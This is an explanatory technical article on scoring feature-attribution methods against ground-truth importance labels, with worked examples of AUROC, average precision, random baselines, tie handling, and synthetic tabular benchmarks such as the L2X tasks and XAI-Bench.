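# Evaluating feature importance estimates against ground-truth labels

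## What is a ground-truth label for feature importance?

Feature attribution is a set of techniques for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. A trained model is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers, called inputs or features, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that a patient will die in hospital or that a photograph shows a bird. The inputs may represent columns of a table, pixels, words or hourly measurements. For a single prediction, an attribution method gives each input a score that should reflect how much that input mattered.

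Dozens of feature attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison of six of them on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. Researchers therefore need a way to tell a good attribution from a bad one. One approach is to choose problems where the experimenter already knows which inputs matter, and to check the attributions against that knowledge. A ground-truth label marks each input as important or not important.

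### Attribution vectors, local and global

For a model f and a case represented as a vector x with d entries, the attribution is a vector of length d whose i-th entry is the score of input i for the prediction f(x). Many methods give signed scores, positive for an input that pushed the prediction up and negative for one that pushed it down. The sign is irrelevant when testing only whether an input mattered, so Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021) take the absolute value in *MIMIC-IF*, a study of mortality prediction from intensive-care records.

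These scores are local, meaning that they concern one prediction. Global importance concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and the two can differ. Suppose a model returns x1 when a switch x3 is on and x2 when the switch is off. All three inputs matter over the dataset, but in any single case either x1 or x2 is unused. Labels that mark all three inputs as important in every case would penalise a local method for correctly giving the unused input a score of zero. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) criticises earlier synthetic tables for this reason, because their labels hold for the dataset as a whole while the methods under test explain single predictions.

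Researchers often build global scores out of local ones. Meng and colleagues rank the inputs within each case, average the ranks over all cases and sort the result. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) instead averages the size of the scores, which gives more weight to cases where the scores are large. The SAGE method skips the local step and measures how much each input contributes to the model's predictive performance over the dataset, so it needs the true outcomes, which most local methods don't need.

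### The methods under test

Gradient methods, also called saliency maps, compute how fast the prediction changes when a feature changes slightly. Where the model is locally flat, the gradient is close to zero, even for a feature that determined the prediction. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. It multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's change from the baseline, and the scores then sum to the difference between the predictions for the actual input and the baseline.

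Occlusion replaces an input, or a patch of inputs, with a neutral value and records how far the prediction falls. LIME generates many perturbed versions of the case, fits a linear model to the predictions for them and uses its coefficients as scores. Shapley-value methods, which come from game theory, add the inputs one at a time and score each input by the average change in the output when it is added, taken over all possible orders.

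Class activation maps apply to image networks whose convolutional layers turn the picture into coarse maps of detected patterns. The method adds up these maps, weighting each by its influence on the class score, and enlarges the result to the size of the image, so it highlights regions more than single pixels. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses attention weights to mix information from different words. Some researchers read these weights as importance scores, although very different weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

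Several of these methods require a definition of an absent input, and the choice affects the scores. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, x1 and x2, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), x2 gets all the credit, because only x2 differs from its baseline value. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases. If the label marks both inputs as important, the second attribution looks like an error, so a benchmark always tests a method together with its settings.

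### The label vector

The ground-truth labels form a third vector of length d, with a 1 for each important input and a 0 for each unimportant one. If the labels are (1, 0, 1, 0) and a method returns the scores (0.7, 0.1, 0.4, 0.0), the method has sorted the inputs perfectly, because both important inputs score higher than both unimportant ones.

Meng and colleagues point out that an attribution method assigns each input a score, so evaluating it is equivalent to evaluating a binary classifier whenever the ground truth is available. The journal version, *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022), makes the same point. Each input is an item to classify, its label is the right answer, and its score serves as the classifier's confidence. Standard measures for classifiers, such as precision, recall and AUROC, therefore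 also apply to attributions. The classifier in this comparison is the attribution method, not the model it explains, which does a different job and may not be a classifier.

A label of 0 or 1 doesn't record how much an input mattered. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead give each input a real-valued true contribution. Other researchers start with a graded quantity and use a cut-off to turn it into a binary label. In one experiment, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) perturbs each input and labels it 1 if the model's output then varies more than it does for 80% of the other inputs. This rule labels roughly a fifth of the inputs as important whatever the model does, and a different cut-off would change the labels for the same model. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoid these problems by building a network in which every marked pixel affects the output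 equally.

The equivalence also does not specify what an input is important for. Meng and colleagues write that the label indicates "whether the feature is important for the problem". A model can solve a problem without using every input that is important for that problem.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two notions of ground truth, which can differ widely. One is based on the process that generated the data and identifies the inputs that carry information about the outcome. The other is based on the model and identifies the inputs that influence its prediction, whether or not it has learned the right relationships.

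Let x1 and x2 be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let x3 be an exact copy of x1. The outcome is x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Suppose a trained model computes x3 XOR x2. It is always correct, so no accuracy test on this data could distinguish it from a model that uses x1 instead of x3.

| Input | In the formula for the outcome | Truth about the data | Truth about the model |
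|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | yes | important | not important |
| x2 | yes | important | important |
| x3 | no | important | important |

Under truth about the data all three inputs are important. None of them is informative alone, since the outcome is a coin flip whatever the value of any one input. But anyone who knows x2 can work out the outcome from x1 or equally well from x3. Under truth about the model x1 drops out: flipping it while x2 and x3 stay fixed leaves the output unchanged, whereas flipping x2 or x3 reverses it. (This check needs a case in which x1 and x3 differ, and the data contain none.)

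An experimenter might also copy the labels from the formula and mark only x1 and x2. An accurate description of the model gives x1 a score of zero and gives x2 and x3 equal positive scores. Measured against these labels, it does worse than random scores would on average, because x1 ranks below the unmarked x3 and x2 only ties with it.

Chen and colleagues found the same split among Shapley-value methods. To score an input, these methods use the model's output when only some inputs are known, so they have to fill in the rest. The interventional version draws the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, while the observational version draws them from cases that match the known ones.

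Suppose x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the three scores must sum to 1/2. In the interventional version, the output stays at its average until both x2 and x3 have been added. Each is the later of the two in half of the orders, so the scores for x1, x2 and x3 are 0, 1/4 and 1/4. In the observational version, x2 and either of the copies, x1 or x3, are enough to determine the output. Of the six orders, x2 completes the pair in four, x1 in one and x3 in one, so the scores are 1/12, 1/3 and 1/12. Both sets of scores are called Shapley values, but the interventional scores match the truth about the model, while the observational scores match the truth about the data.

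The effect also appears in real data. Chen and colleagues used survey records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years. The model's inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The records also included body mass index, which the model did not use. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no importance, but observational Shapley values gave it some because it correlates with the inputs that the model does use.

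They argue that the right ground truth depends on the purpose, and support this with two further experiments. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants tried to lower the default risk that a model predicted for them by changing the inputs that an attribution ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, as expected, since changing an input that the model ignores doesn't change its prediction.

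The other experiment used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the summed expression of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few inputs from each correlated group and drop the others. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer that ranking. For most uses of explainable AI, however, Chen and colleagues recommend importance estimates that are true to the model, since the goal is to explain the model.

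The labels in synthetic benchmarks usually come from the data, on the assumption that an accurate model has learned the intended rule. Zhang and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. They designed images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the class, and trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Tests showed that the network used only the objects at the edge. The researchers connect this result with the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where many equally accurate models use different information.

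Two other papers report similar problems. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) re-examined an earlier image dataset and found that a model could reach high accuracy using the foreground alone, the background alone or both together, which undermines any label that assumes the model uses a particular one of these. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example on synthetic data where importance scores taken from the formula that generated the data labels do not match the trained model's decision surface.

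Careful design can narrow the gap. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of shape (circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty) over busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds have the same distribution in all six classes, so they cannot help a model guess the class. This still does not settle which part of the shape the network uses. Zhang and colleagues ask, for example, whether a network uses the whole of a square, its sides or just its corners. An attribution that highlights the background of such images is probably wrong, but one that highlights only the corners may be right and still miss most of the labelled pixels.

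### Faithfulness and plausibility

Labels can also come from people, which makes it important to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. When people provide the labels, an attribution is plausible to the extent that it matches what they would point to. For example, if a network recognises a species of bird by the trees behind it, a faithful heat map would highlight the trees, but people would find one that highlights the bird more plausible.

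Jacovi and Goldberg consider the second kind of error more dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not catch this error. In another of their hypothetical examples, a system highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no special part in the prediction.

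They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-provided labels. People need explanations because they cannot tell which inputs an opaque model used, so their labels reflect which inputs they think it should have used. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* makes the same objection to two earlier evaluations. One compared the words a text model selected with human annotations, although a model can reach high accuracy by relying on quirks of grammar. The other compared attributions for a cancer model with scientific knowledge, although a model that performs well may rely on other signals.

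Labels that follow from the design of a dataset are less subjective than annotations, but they also indicate which features a model should use. They test faithfulness only to the extent that the model has learned to use those features. When a method scores badly against them, the problem may lie in either the method or the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They want researchers to assess how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. The problem remains open. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

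### Where the labels come from

Meng and colleagues name four sources of labels. With synthetic data, the experimenter writes the rule that generates the outcome and marks the inputs that the rule uses, as Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues did in 2020 for time series. With tasks built by hand, the experimenter sets a problem whose answer depends on inputs chosen beforehand, for instance by adding a pattern to existing data and tying the outcome to it. For some graph problems, such as whether a molecule contains a certain group of atoms, a program can compute the answer and mark the atoms responsible. In expert annotation, specialists such as doctors mark the inputs they consider relevant to a case.

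The first three sources provide ground truth about the data, and annotation provides a standard of plausibility, but none of the four involves inspecting the model. All four also require someone to know or decide which inputs matter. In healthcare, as Meng and colleagues point out, that is usually what researchers are trying to find out.

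## How is an attribution scored against such labels?

To score an attribution, an experimenter ranks the inputs from highest to lowest attributed importance, selects every input above a cut-off, and counts how many of those are labelled important. Moving the cut-off from the top of the list to the bottom produces a series of counts. Some measures use one point in that series and others summarise all of it.

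### Counting correct and incorrect selections

Suppose there are N inputs, of which R are important, so the prevalence is R/N. The experimenter selects the k inputs with the highest scores. Important inputs among them are true positives (TP) and unimportant ones are false positives (FP). Four ratios follow from these counts:

- precision = TP / k, the share of selected inputs that are important
- false discovery rate = FP / k, which is 1 minus the precision
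- recall, or true positive rate = TP / R, the share of important inputs that are selected
- false positive rate = FP / (N − R), the share of unimportant inputs that are selected

The false discovery rate and the false positive rate have similar names but different denominators, and they can differ widely when important inputs are rare.

Take a case with 10 inputs, 3 of them important, and an attribution that ranks the important ones 1st, 3rd and 6th.

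| Inputs selected (k) | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 3/10 | 1 | 1 |

### AUROC and average precision

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and AUROC is the area under it. Each unimportant input moves the curve 1/7 to the right, at a height equal to the recall so far. That height is 1/3 for the input at rank 2, 2/3 for the two at ranks 4 and 5, and 1 for the last four. The area is (1/3 + 4/3 + 4)/7 = 17/21, or 0.81.

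Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 3 × 7 = 21 ways to pair an important input with an unimportant one, and the attribution puts 17 of these pairs in the right order. In general:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + half the tied pairs) / (R × (N − R))

Average precision is the usual summary of the precision-recall curve. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) defines it as the mean of the precision values at the ranks where an important input appears. Here, the important inputs are at ranks 1, 3 and 6, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 = 0.72. This equals the area under the curve (AUPRC) if steps connect the curve's points.

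### Measures with a single cut-off

Precision at k is the fraction of the k highest-scored inputs that are labelled important. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which presents a benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes, sets k to R, the number of important pixels. Precision and recall are then equal, because both divide by R. In the example, precision at 3 is 2/3.

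The pointing game uses only the top-ranked input. The attribution scores a hit if that input is labeled important, and the score for a dataset is the share of cases with a hit. The example is a hit, and would still be one if the other two important inputs were ranked last.

Intersection over union divides the number of inputs that are both selected and important by the number that are either. With the top 3 selected, 2 inputs are in both sets and 4 are in at least one, which gives 0.5. If k equals R, intersection over union is p/(2 − p), where p is precision at k, so both measures rank attributions identically for any one case. If the cut-off is free, a high value requires the selected region to match the whole labelled area. CLEVR-XAI favours a weaker requirement, that most of the attribution lies inside the label.

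Their second measure is therefore the share of attribution mass inside the label, which is the sum of the important inputs' scores divided by the sum of all scores. For scores of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4, 0.0) and labels of (1, 0, 1, 0), it is 1.1/1.2 = 0.92. It needs no cut-off, but the scores must not be negative. An attribution that puts all its mass on one important input gets a perfect 1, even if the label marks other inputs as important too.

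Researchers adapt these measures to particular kinds of data, for instance by weighting them over time steps or by comparing the attribution with the closest of several valid answers.

### When important inputs are rare

A second example has 1,000 inputs, again with 3 important ones, at ranks 10, 20 and 30. They have 9, 18 and 27 unimportant inputs above them, so 54 of the 3 × 997 = 2,991 pairs are in the wrong order. AUROC is 1 − 54/2,991 = 0.98. Average precision is (1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30)/3 = 0.10, and precision at 3 is zero.

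Both numbers describe the same ranking. With 30 inputs selected, the false positive rate is 27/997, or under 3%, while the false discovery rate is 27/30, or 90%. The first relevant input in the list comes after nine irrelevant ones. AUROC depends on the false positive rate, whose large denominator makes 27 errors look negligible.

Adding easy inputs widens the gap between AUROC and average precision. If the 10-input case gained 990 blank background pixels, all ranked last, AUROC would rise from 0.81 to 0.999, but average precision would stay at 0.72. AUROC on an image benchmark can therefore be high mainly because most of each picture is empty.

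*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates the effect with 20 items. A classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 has a precision of 0.6 when there are 10 positives and 10 negatives, but only 0.33 when there are 5 positives and 15 negatives. Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall plots for imbalanced data.

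In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common claim that class imbalance alone makes AUPRC the better measure. They show that AUROC equals 1 minus the average false positive rate at the scores of the positive items. AUPRC divides that rate by the share of all items with higher scores, which gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking.

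In the 10-input case, swapping the inputs at ranks 2 and 3 corrects one pair, as does swapping those at ranks 5 and 6, so either swap raises AUROC by 1/21. Average precision rises from 0.72 to 0.83 with the swap near the top, but only to 0.76 with the lower one.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between average precision and AUROC should depend on which errors matter. They see no reason to favour correcting errors near the top of the ranking when comparing models without a particular use in mind. But people usually use attributions by looking at the brightest part of a heat map or the first few rows of a list, and average precision suits that use. AUROC is more suitable if the aim is to separate all the relevant inputs, including those far down the list, from the rest.

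### Random baselines

A score means little unless we know what random numbers would score. For AUROC, the expected random score is always 0.5, though an attribution that ranks every important input last scores 0. For precision at k and the pointing game, the expected random score is the prevalence, which is the fraction of inputs labeled important. The expected share of mass inside the label is also the prevalence if the scores are shuffled among the inputs.

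When there are many inputs, a random ranking has an expected average precision close to the prevalence, the fraction of inputs labeled positive. Saito and Rehmsmeier give a random baseline for AUPRC of 0.5 with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and 0.09 with one positive to ten negatives. An AUPRC of 0.4 would therefore be worse than chance in the first case and far better than chance in the second.

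For short lists, Bestgen shows that the prevalence is too low a baseline. With 5 items, 2 of them relevant, he lists all ten possible rankings and finds a mean average precision of 0.593, not 0.40. The reason is that average precision uses the precision only at ranks where a relevant item appears, and that item counts towards its own precision. If the input at rank n is important, each of the n − 1 inputs above it is important with probability (R − 1)/(N − 1). Averaging the resulting precision over all ranks gives

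expected average precision = [H + (R − 1)(N − H)/(N − 1)] / N, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

According to Bestgen, the difference from the prevalence is below 0.01 when there are at least 600 items. Many synthetic tables have far fewer than 600 columns.

| Measure | 10 inputs: attribution | 10 inputs: random | 1,000 inputs: attribution | 1,000 inputs: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
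| Average precision | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.0095 |
| Precision at 3 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Pointing game | hit | 0.30 | miss | 0.003 |
| Intersection over union, top 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.002 |

The average precision of 0.10 is over ten times its baseline, while 0.72 is only 1.6 times its baseline. Scores from random rankings also vary around their average. Of the 120 possible placements of 3 important inputs among 10, 11 have an average precision of at least 0.72, so a random ranking does this well about 9% of the time. A random ranking puts all three important inputs in the top 30 of 1,000 only about once in 41,000 tries. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) derives formulas for the mean and variance of a truncated version of the measure, so researchers can judge whether a result exceeds random variation. In practice, researchers average over many cases,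 and a mean of 0.72 over 100 independent 10-input cases would be far above what random rankings produce.

In *Utilizing Segment Anything Model for Assessing Localization of GRAD-CAM in Medical Imaging*, Kellener, Ngo and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect malaria in blood smears. They compared its class activation maps with boxes that people had drawn around infected cells and with tighter outlines that a segmentation model traced inside those boxes. Mean AUROC was 0.78 with both, but mean AUPRC fell from 0.30 with the boxes to 0.22 with the outlines. The researchers regard the outlines as the more rigorous test. However, interpreting the drop requires accounting for the baseline, because smaller labels lower the prevalence and so reduce AUPRC even for random scores.

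Random scores can also be too weak a comparison. In eye-tracking research, the labels are the places where people looked, and people tend to look at the centre of a picture. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) reports that using the same centre-weighted map for every image gets a high AUROC on such data. Shuffled AUROC corrects for this by taking its negative examples from places where people looked in other images, which lowers that map's score to 0.5. An attribution benchmark whose important objects are mostly in the middle of the image needs a similar control.

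Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used AUC-Borji, which draws negatives at random from the whole image, and found that gradient methods score close to 0.5 on silhouettes of birds. They attribute this to a penalty for centre bias. But according to the 2016 comparison, it is shuffled AUC that penalises centre bias, while AUC-Borji approximates ordinary AUROC, so the low scores probably have another cause.

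### Choices that change the result

**Absolute or signed scores.** Ranking by signed score puts an input with a large negative score at the bottom, however much it mattered. Suppose the input ranked third by absolute value in the 10-input case has a negative score and all the others are positive. Ranking by signed score moves it to rank 10, which lowers AUROC from 0.81 to 0.52 and average precision from 0.72 to 0.57. Absolute values are the right choice if the labels mark importance in either direction, and signed scores are if the labels mark only evidence for the predicted class.

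In colour images, each pixel has three colour values and often three scores, which must be combined into one. The CLEVR-XAI researchers found no consensus on how to do this. They tried ten ways, such as adding the scores or taking the largest, and reported the best result for each attribution method on each measure. This avoids penalising a method for a poor choice of combination, but it uses the labels to help make that choice. A user without labels cannot do the same and may get worse results.

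An experimenter can compute a metric such as AUROC for each case and average the results, or pool the inputs of all cases into one list and compute it once. Suppose one case has attribution scores of 0.9 for its important input and 0.5 for its unimportant one, and another has 0.4 and 0.1. Each case has an AUROC of 1. After pooling, the important input with 0.4 ranks below the unimportant one with 0.5, and AUROC falls to 3/4. The pooled AUROC also depends on whether scores are comparable between cases, which many attribution methods do not guarantee.

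Pooling cases into one AUPRC can also give them unequal influence. McDermott and colleagues prove a related result for two groups of people. If positives are rare enough in one group and its scores are well calibrated, the correction that most improves the overall AUPRC is almost certainly in the other group. By analogy, a pooled AUPRC may mainly reflect the cases with many important inputs.

Averaging gives every case the same weight, but the mean can hide large differences between cases. In the malaria study, the mean AUROC was 0.78 and the median was 0.92, so the maps matched the labels well on most images and very badly on some.

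Attributions often contain tied scores. Occlusion gives a whole patch the same score, LIME often does the same for a segment of an image, and some methods give many inputs a score of zero. AUROC by convention counts a tied pair as half correct, but average precision has no agreed rule for ties. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) ran ten popular tools on the same classifier of blood cells and got six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams ranked first with some tools and last with others.

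An attribution that gives all 10 inputs a score of zero contains no information, yet its AUPRC depends heavily on the rule:

- Treating all the tied inputs as a single step gives the prevalence, 0.30.
- Averaging over random orders of the tied inputs gives 0.45.
- Drawing a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to the final point gives 0.65.
- Keeping the inputs in their original order gives 1.00 if the important ones happen to come first and 0.22 if they come last.

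The last rule is especially risky for synthetic tables, where the important columns may well come first. Chen, Miao and colleagues advise against straight-line interpolation and ask researchers to report the tool, its version and its method.

**Cases without important inputs.** If the labels mark nothing in a case as important, AUROC has no pairs to compare and average precision has no recall to compute, so both are undefined. Experimenters usually skip such cases. Kellener and colleagues, for example, scored only the 886 images that contained infected cells, so their scores don't measure what the maps highlight in healthy samples. Pooling the inputs from all cases into one list keeps these cases, because their inputs are added as unimportant ones.

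### What a binary label leaves out

A binary label discards both the size and the sign of an input's contribution. AUROC and average precision also reduce the attribution to a ranking. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) shows two maps with the same pattern and the same AUROC, although one predicts much larger differences between locations.

When the true contribution of each input is known, an attribution can be scored with graded measures such as Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the inputs by attribution and by true contribution, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are opposite. Unlike AUROC, it penalises a wrong order among the important inputs, but it still doesn't measure the size of the gaps between their values.

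Exact Shapley values can serve as the reference for methods designed to approximate them. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) computes the Pearson correlation between the attribution and the exact values. Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the scores but ignores their overall scale. Doubling every score therefore leaves the correlation unchanged, but it would change a distance such as the root of the summed squared differences. Finding the exact values takes a lot of computation, because each one requires the model's expected output for every subset of inputs, which means 1,024 subsets for 10 inputs and over a billion for 30. Synthetic data help because the experimenter knows the distribution needed to fill in the missing inputs.

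This reference also depends on which version of Shapley values is used. In the earlier example with the copied coin flip, the interventional and observational values have a correlation of only 0.5, so a perfect calculation of one version would get a mediocre score against the other.

Two further measures compare how the attribution e and the true contributions g divide importance among the inputs, after rescaling each to sum to 1. Histogram similarity is the sum of min(eᵢ, gᵢ) over all inputs. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical vectors. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the sum of gᵢ × log(gᵢ/eᵢ). Lower is better, and 0 means the vectors are identical. *Learning Saliency Prediction From Sparse Fixation Pixel Map* (2018), which uses both measures for eye-tracking maps, notes that the divergence is not symmetric, so swapping e and g generally changes the result.

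Suppose the true contributions of three inputs are (0.8, 0.2, 0), so their binary labels are (1, 1, 0). One attribution gives nonzero scores to the first two inputs but swaps their sizes, while another gives a nonzero score only to the first.

| Measure | Attribution (0.2, 0.8, 0) | Attribution (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Histogram similarity | 0.40 | 0.80 |
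| Kullback-Leibler divergence (natural logarithm) | 0.83 | infinite |

The attribution that reverses the sizes scores better on AUROC and the divergence, while the one that misses an input scores better on the other two measures. The divergence is infinite for the attribution that misses an input, because that input has a true contribution of 0.2 but a score of zero. Researchers avoid this by adding a small constant to the scores, but then the constant largely determines the result. Adding 0.001 gives a divergence of about 0.88, and adding 0.0000000001 gives about 4.1.

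Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found the same kind of conflict on their bird silhouettes, where the true contribution of a part, such as a wing, is the fall in the model's output when they remove it. Of six methods, LIME had the highest AUC-Borji, 0.93, and the lowest histogram similarity, 0.29. They explain that LIME worked on segments that separate the bird from the background, so it ranked the bird above the background but divided the importance wrongly among the bird's parts. The plain gradient had an AUC-Borji of 0.50 and a similarity of 0.38. Its lead over LIME in similarity is small compared with the variation between images, since the gradient's similarity had a standard deviation of 0.43.

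Histogram similarity and Kullback-Leibler divergence don't accept negative values, so both lose the sign of a contribution, as binary labels do. Correlations can keep the sign if the true contributions are signed. *Visual explanation of black-box model* (2021) compares heat maps with eye-tracking data using AUROC, Spearman correlation and Kullback-Leibler divergence, on the grounds that a conclusion is more robust when different measures support it.

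## How are data tables with known important columns made, and which methods find them?

Tables are the easiest kind of data to label because an experimenter can write the rule that produces the outcome. Experimenters usually draw the columns from a known distribution, compute the outcome from a chosen few, and leave the rest as noise or decoys. They then train a model on the resulting rows and compare its attributions with the chosen columns. These labels identify the columns that determine the outcome in the data, but the model may rely on different ones.

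### Four standard tasks

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced L2X in *Learning to Explain*. This attribution method trains a second network to pick, for each row, a fixed number of columns that together reveal as much as possible about the model's output. They tested it on four tasks built from normally distributed random columns. A formula turns each row into a score s, and the probability of outcome 1 is proportional to e^s. If outcome 0 has weight 1, that probability is e^s/(1 + e^s), so a positive score makes outcome 1 more likely than outcome 0.

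| Task | Score s | Columns labelled important |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | X1 × X2 | 1 and 2 |
| Orange skin | X1² + X2² + X3² + X4² − 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Additive | −100 sin(2X1) + 2 abs(X2) + X3 + e^(−X4) | 1 to 4 |
| Switching | orange skin on X2 to X5, or additive on X6 to X9, depending on X1 | 1, plus the four in use |

In the XOR task, the outcome is likely to be 1 when X1 and X2 have the same sign, and neither column is informative alone. In the orange-skin task, the outcome is likely to be 1 when the point lies outside a sphere of radius 2. Each column in this task is informative alone, because a value far from zero makes a 1 more likely, but none is linearly correlated with the outcome.

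In the switching task, the columns labelled important differ from row to row. X1 is drawn from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3, and which one it comes from determines which four other columns produce the outcome. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which centre goes with which four columns. X1 is labelled important in every row, but a perfect model's gradient with respect to X1 would usually be near zero, because a small change in X1 leaves the same four columns in use.

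Chen, Song and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on each task and used 10,000 rows to compare L2X with five other methods, including LIME, the plain gradient and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. They scored each method by the median rank it gave the important columns in each row. L2X did best on the additive and switching tasks. On XOR, it tied with SHAP and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. On orange skin, every method came close to the optimum.

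L2X's inventors ran these tests of it and gave it the number of columns to pick. The median rank can also miss errors. With five important columns, the best possible median rank is 3, but a method that ranks them 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 8th and 9th also gets 3.

The additive task has a more serious problem. Its first term ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three add up to about 3 on average. By a rough calculation, those three terms change which outcome is more likely in only about 1% of rows, so a network could ignore X2, X3 and X4 and lose almost no accuracy. Chen, Song and colleagues inferred from the networks' error rates that they had captured the important columns, but on this task the error rate is little evidence that they captured those three.

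Both branches of the switching task mark five columns as important, which suits a method that picks a fixed number. In *INVASE* (2019), Yoon et al. used a selector network that can choose a different number of columns for each row. They report that it clearly outperformed existing methods on synthetic and real data, but this was again a test of their own method.

### Exact Shapley values from a known distribution

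An experimenter can see from a formula which columns matter, but not how much credit each deserves in a given row. XAI-Bench, a library Liu and colleagues released in 2021, addresses this by using columns whose joint distribution is known exactly, which makes it possible to compute exact Shapley values. On real data, an experimenter has to estimate how the unknown columns behave given the known ones, often from very few matching rows, but for normally distributed columns a formula gives this conditional distribution.

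Split the columns into an unknown group 1 and a known group 2, with means μ1 and μ2 and covariance blocks Σ11, Σ12, Σ21 and Σ22. Once group 2 takes the values x2, group 1 is still normally distributed, with

mean = μ1 + Σ12 Σ22⁻¹ (x2 − μ2)

covariance = Σ11 − Σ12 Σ22⁻¹ Σ21

(The paper prints a plus sign in the second formula, which would mean that knowing some columns increases the uncertainty about the rest.) The experimenter can draw rows from this distribution, run the model on them and average the outputs. Repeating this for every subset of columns gives the Shapley values.

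In the library's linear task, the columns have weights 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the first column has no effect on the outcome. In a version with two columns, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between them, a perfect model returns x2. For the row (2, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0. Knowing that x1 = 2 raises the expected value of x2 to 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the output. Whichever column comes first is therefore credited with the full 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each column a Shapley value of 1/2.

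The reference uses observational Shapley values, which here give half the credit to a column that neither the formula nor the model uses. The library also offers interventional Shapley values, which give that column 0 and the other column 1.

The outcome can also be a sum of curved functions adapted from the L2X tasks, a sum of step functions, or a linear formula whose weights reverse order when the columns sum to a negative number. The setting ρ fixes the correlation between every pair of columns. Liu and colleagues trained a standard neural network on the curved task with ρ = 0.5 and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the Shapley values. Over ten trials, SHAPR, a variant of SHAP that accounts for correlations between columns, had the highest average correlation at 0.93, followed by SHAP at 0.81 and LIME at 0.71. L2X averaged −0.01, about the same as random numbers.

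Liu and colleagues had no method of their own in this comparison, but SHAPR won largely because it approximates the observational values, which they chose as the reference. L2X picks a set of columns without trying to divide credit among them, which helps explain why it led in its inventors' tests but failed here.

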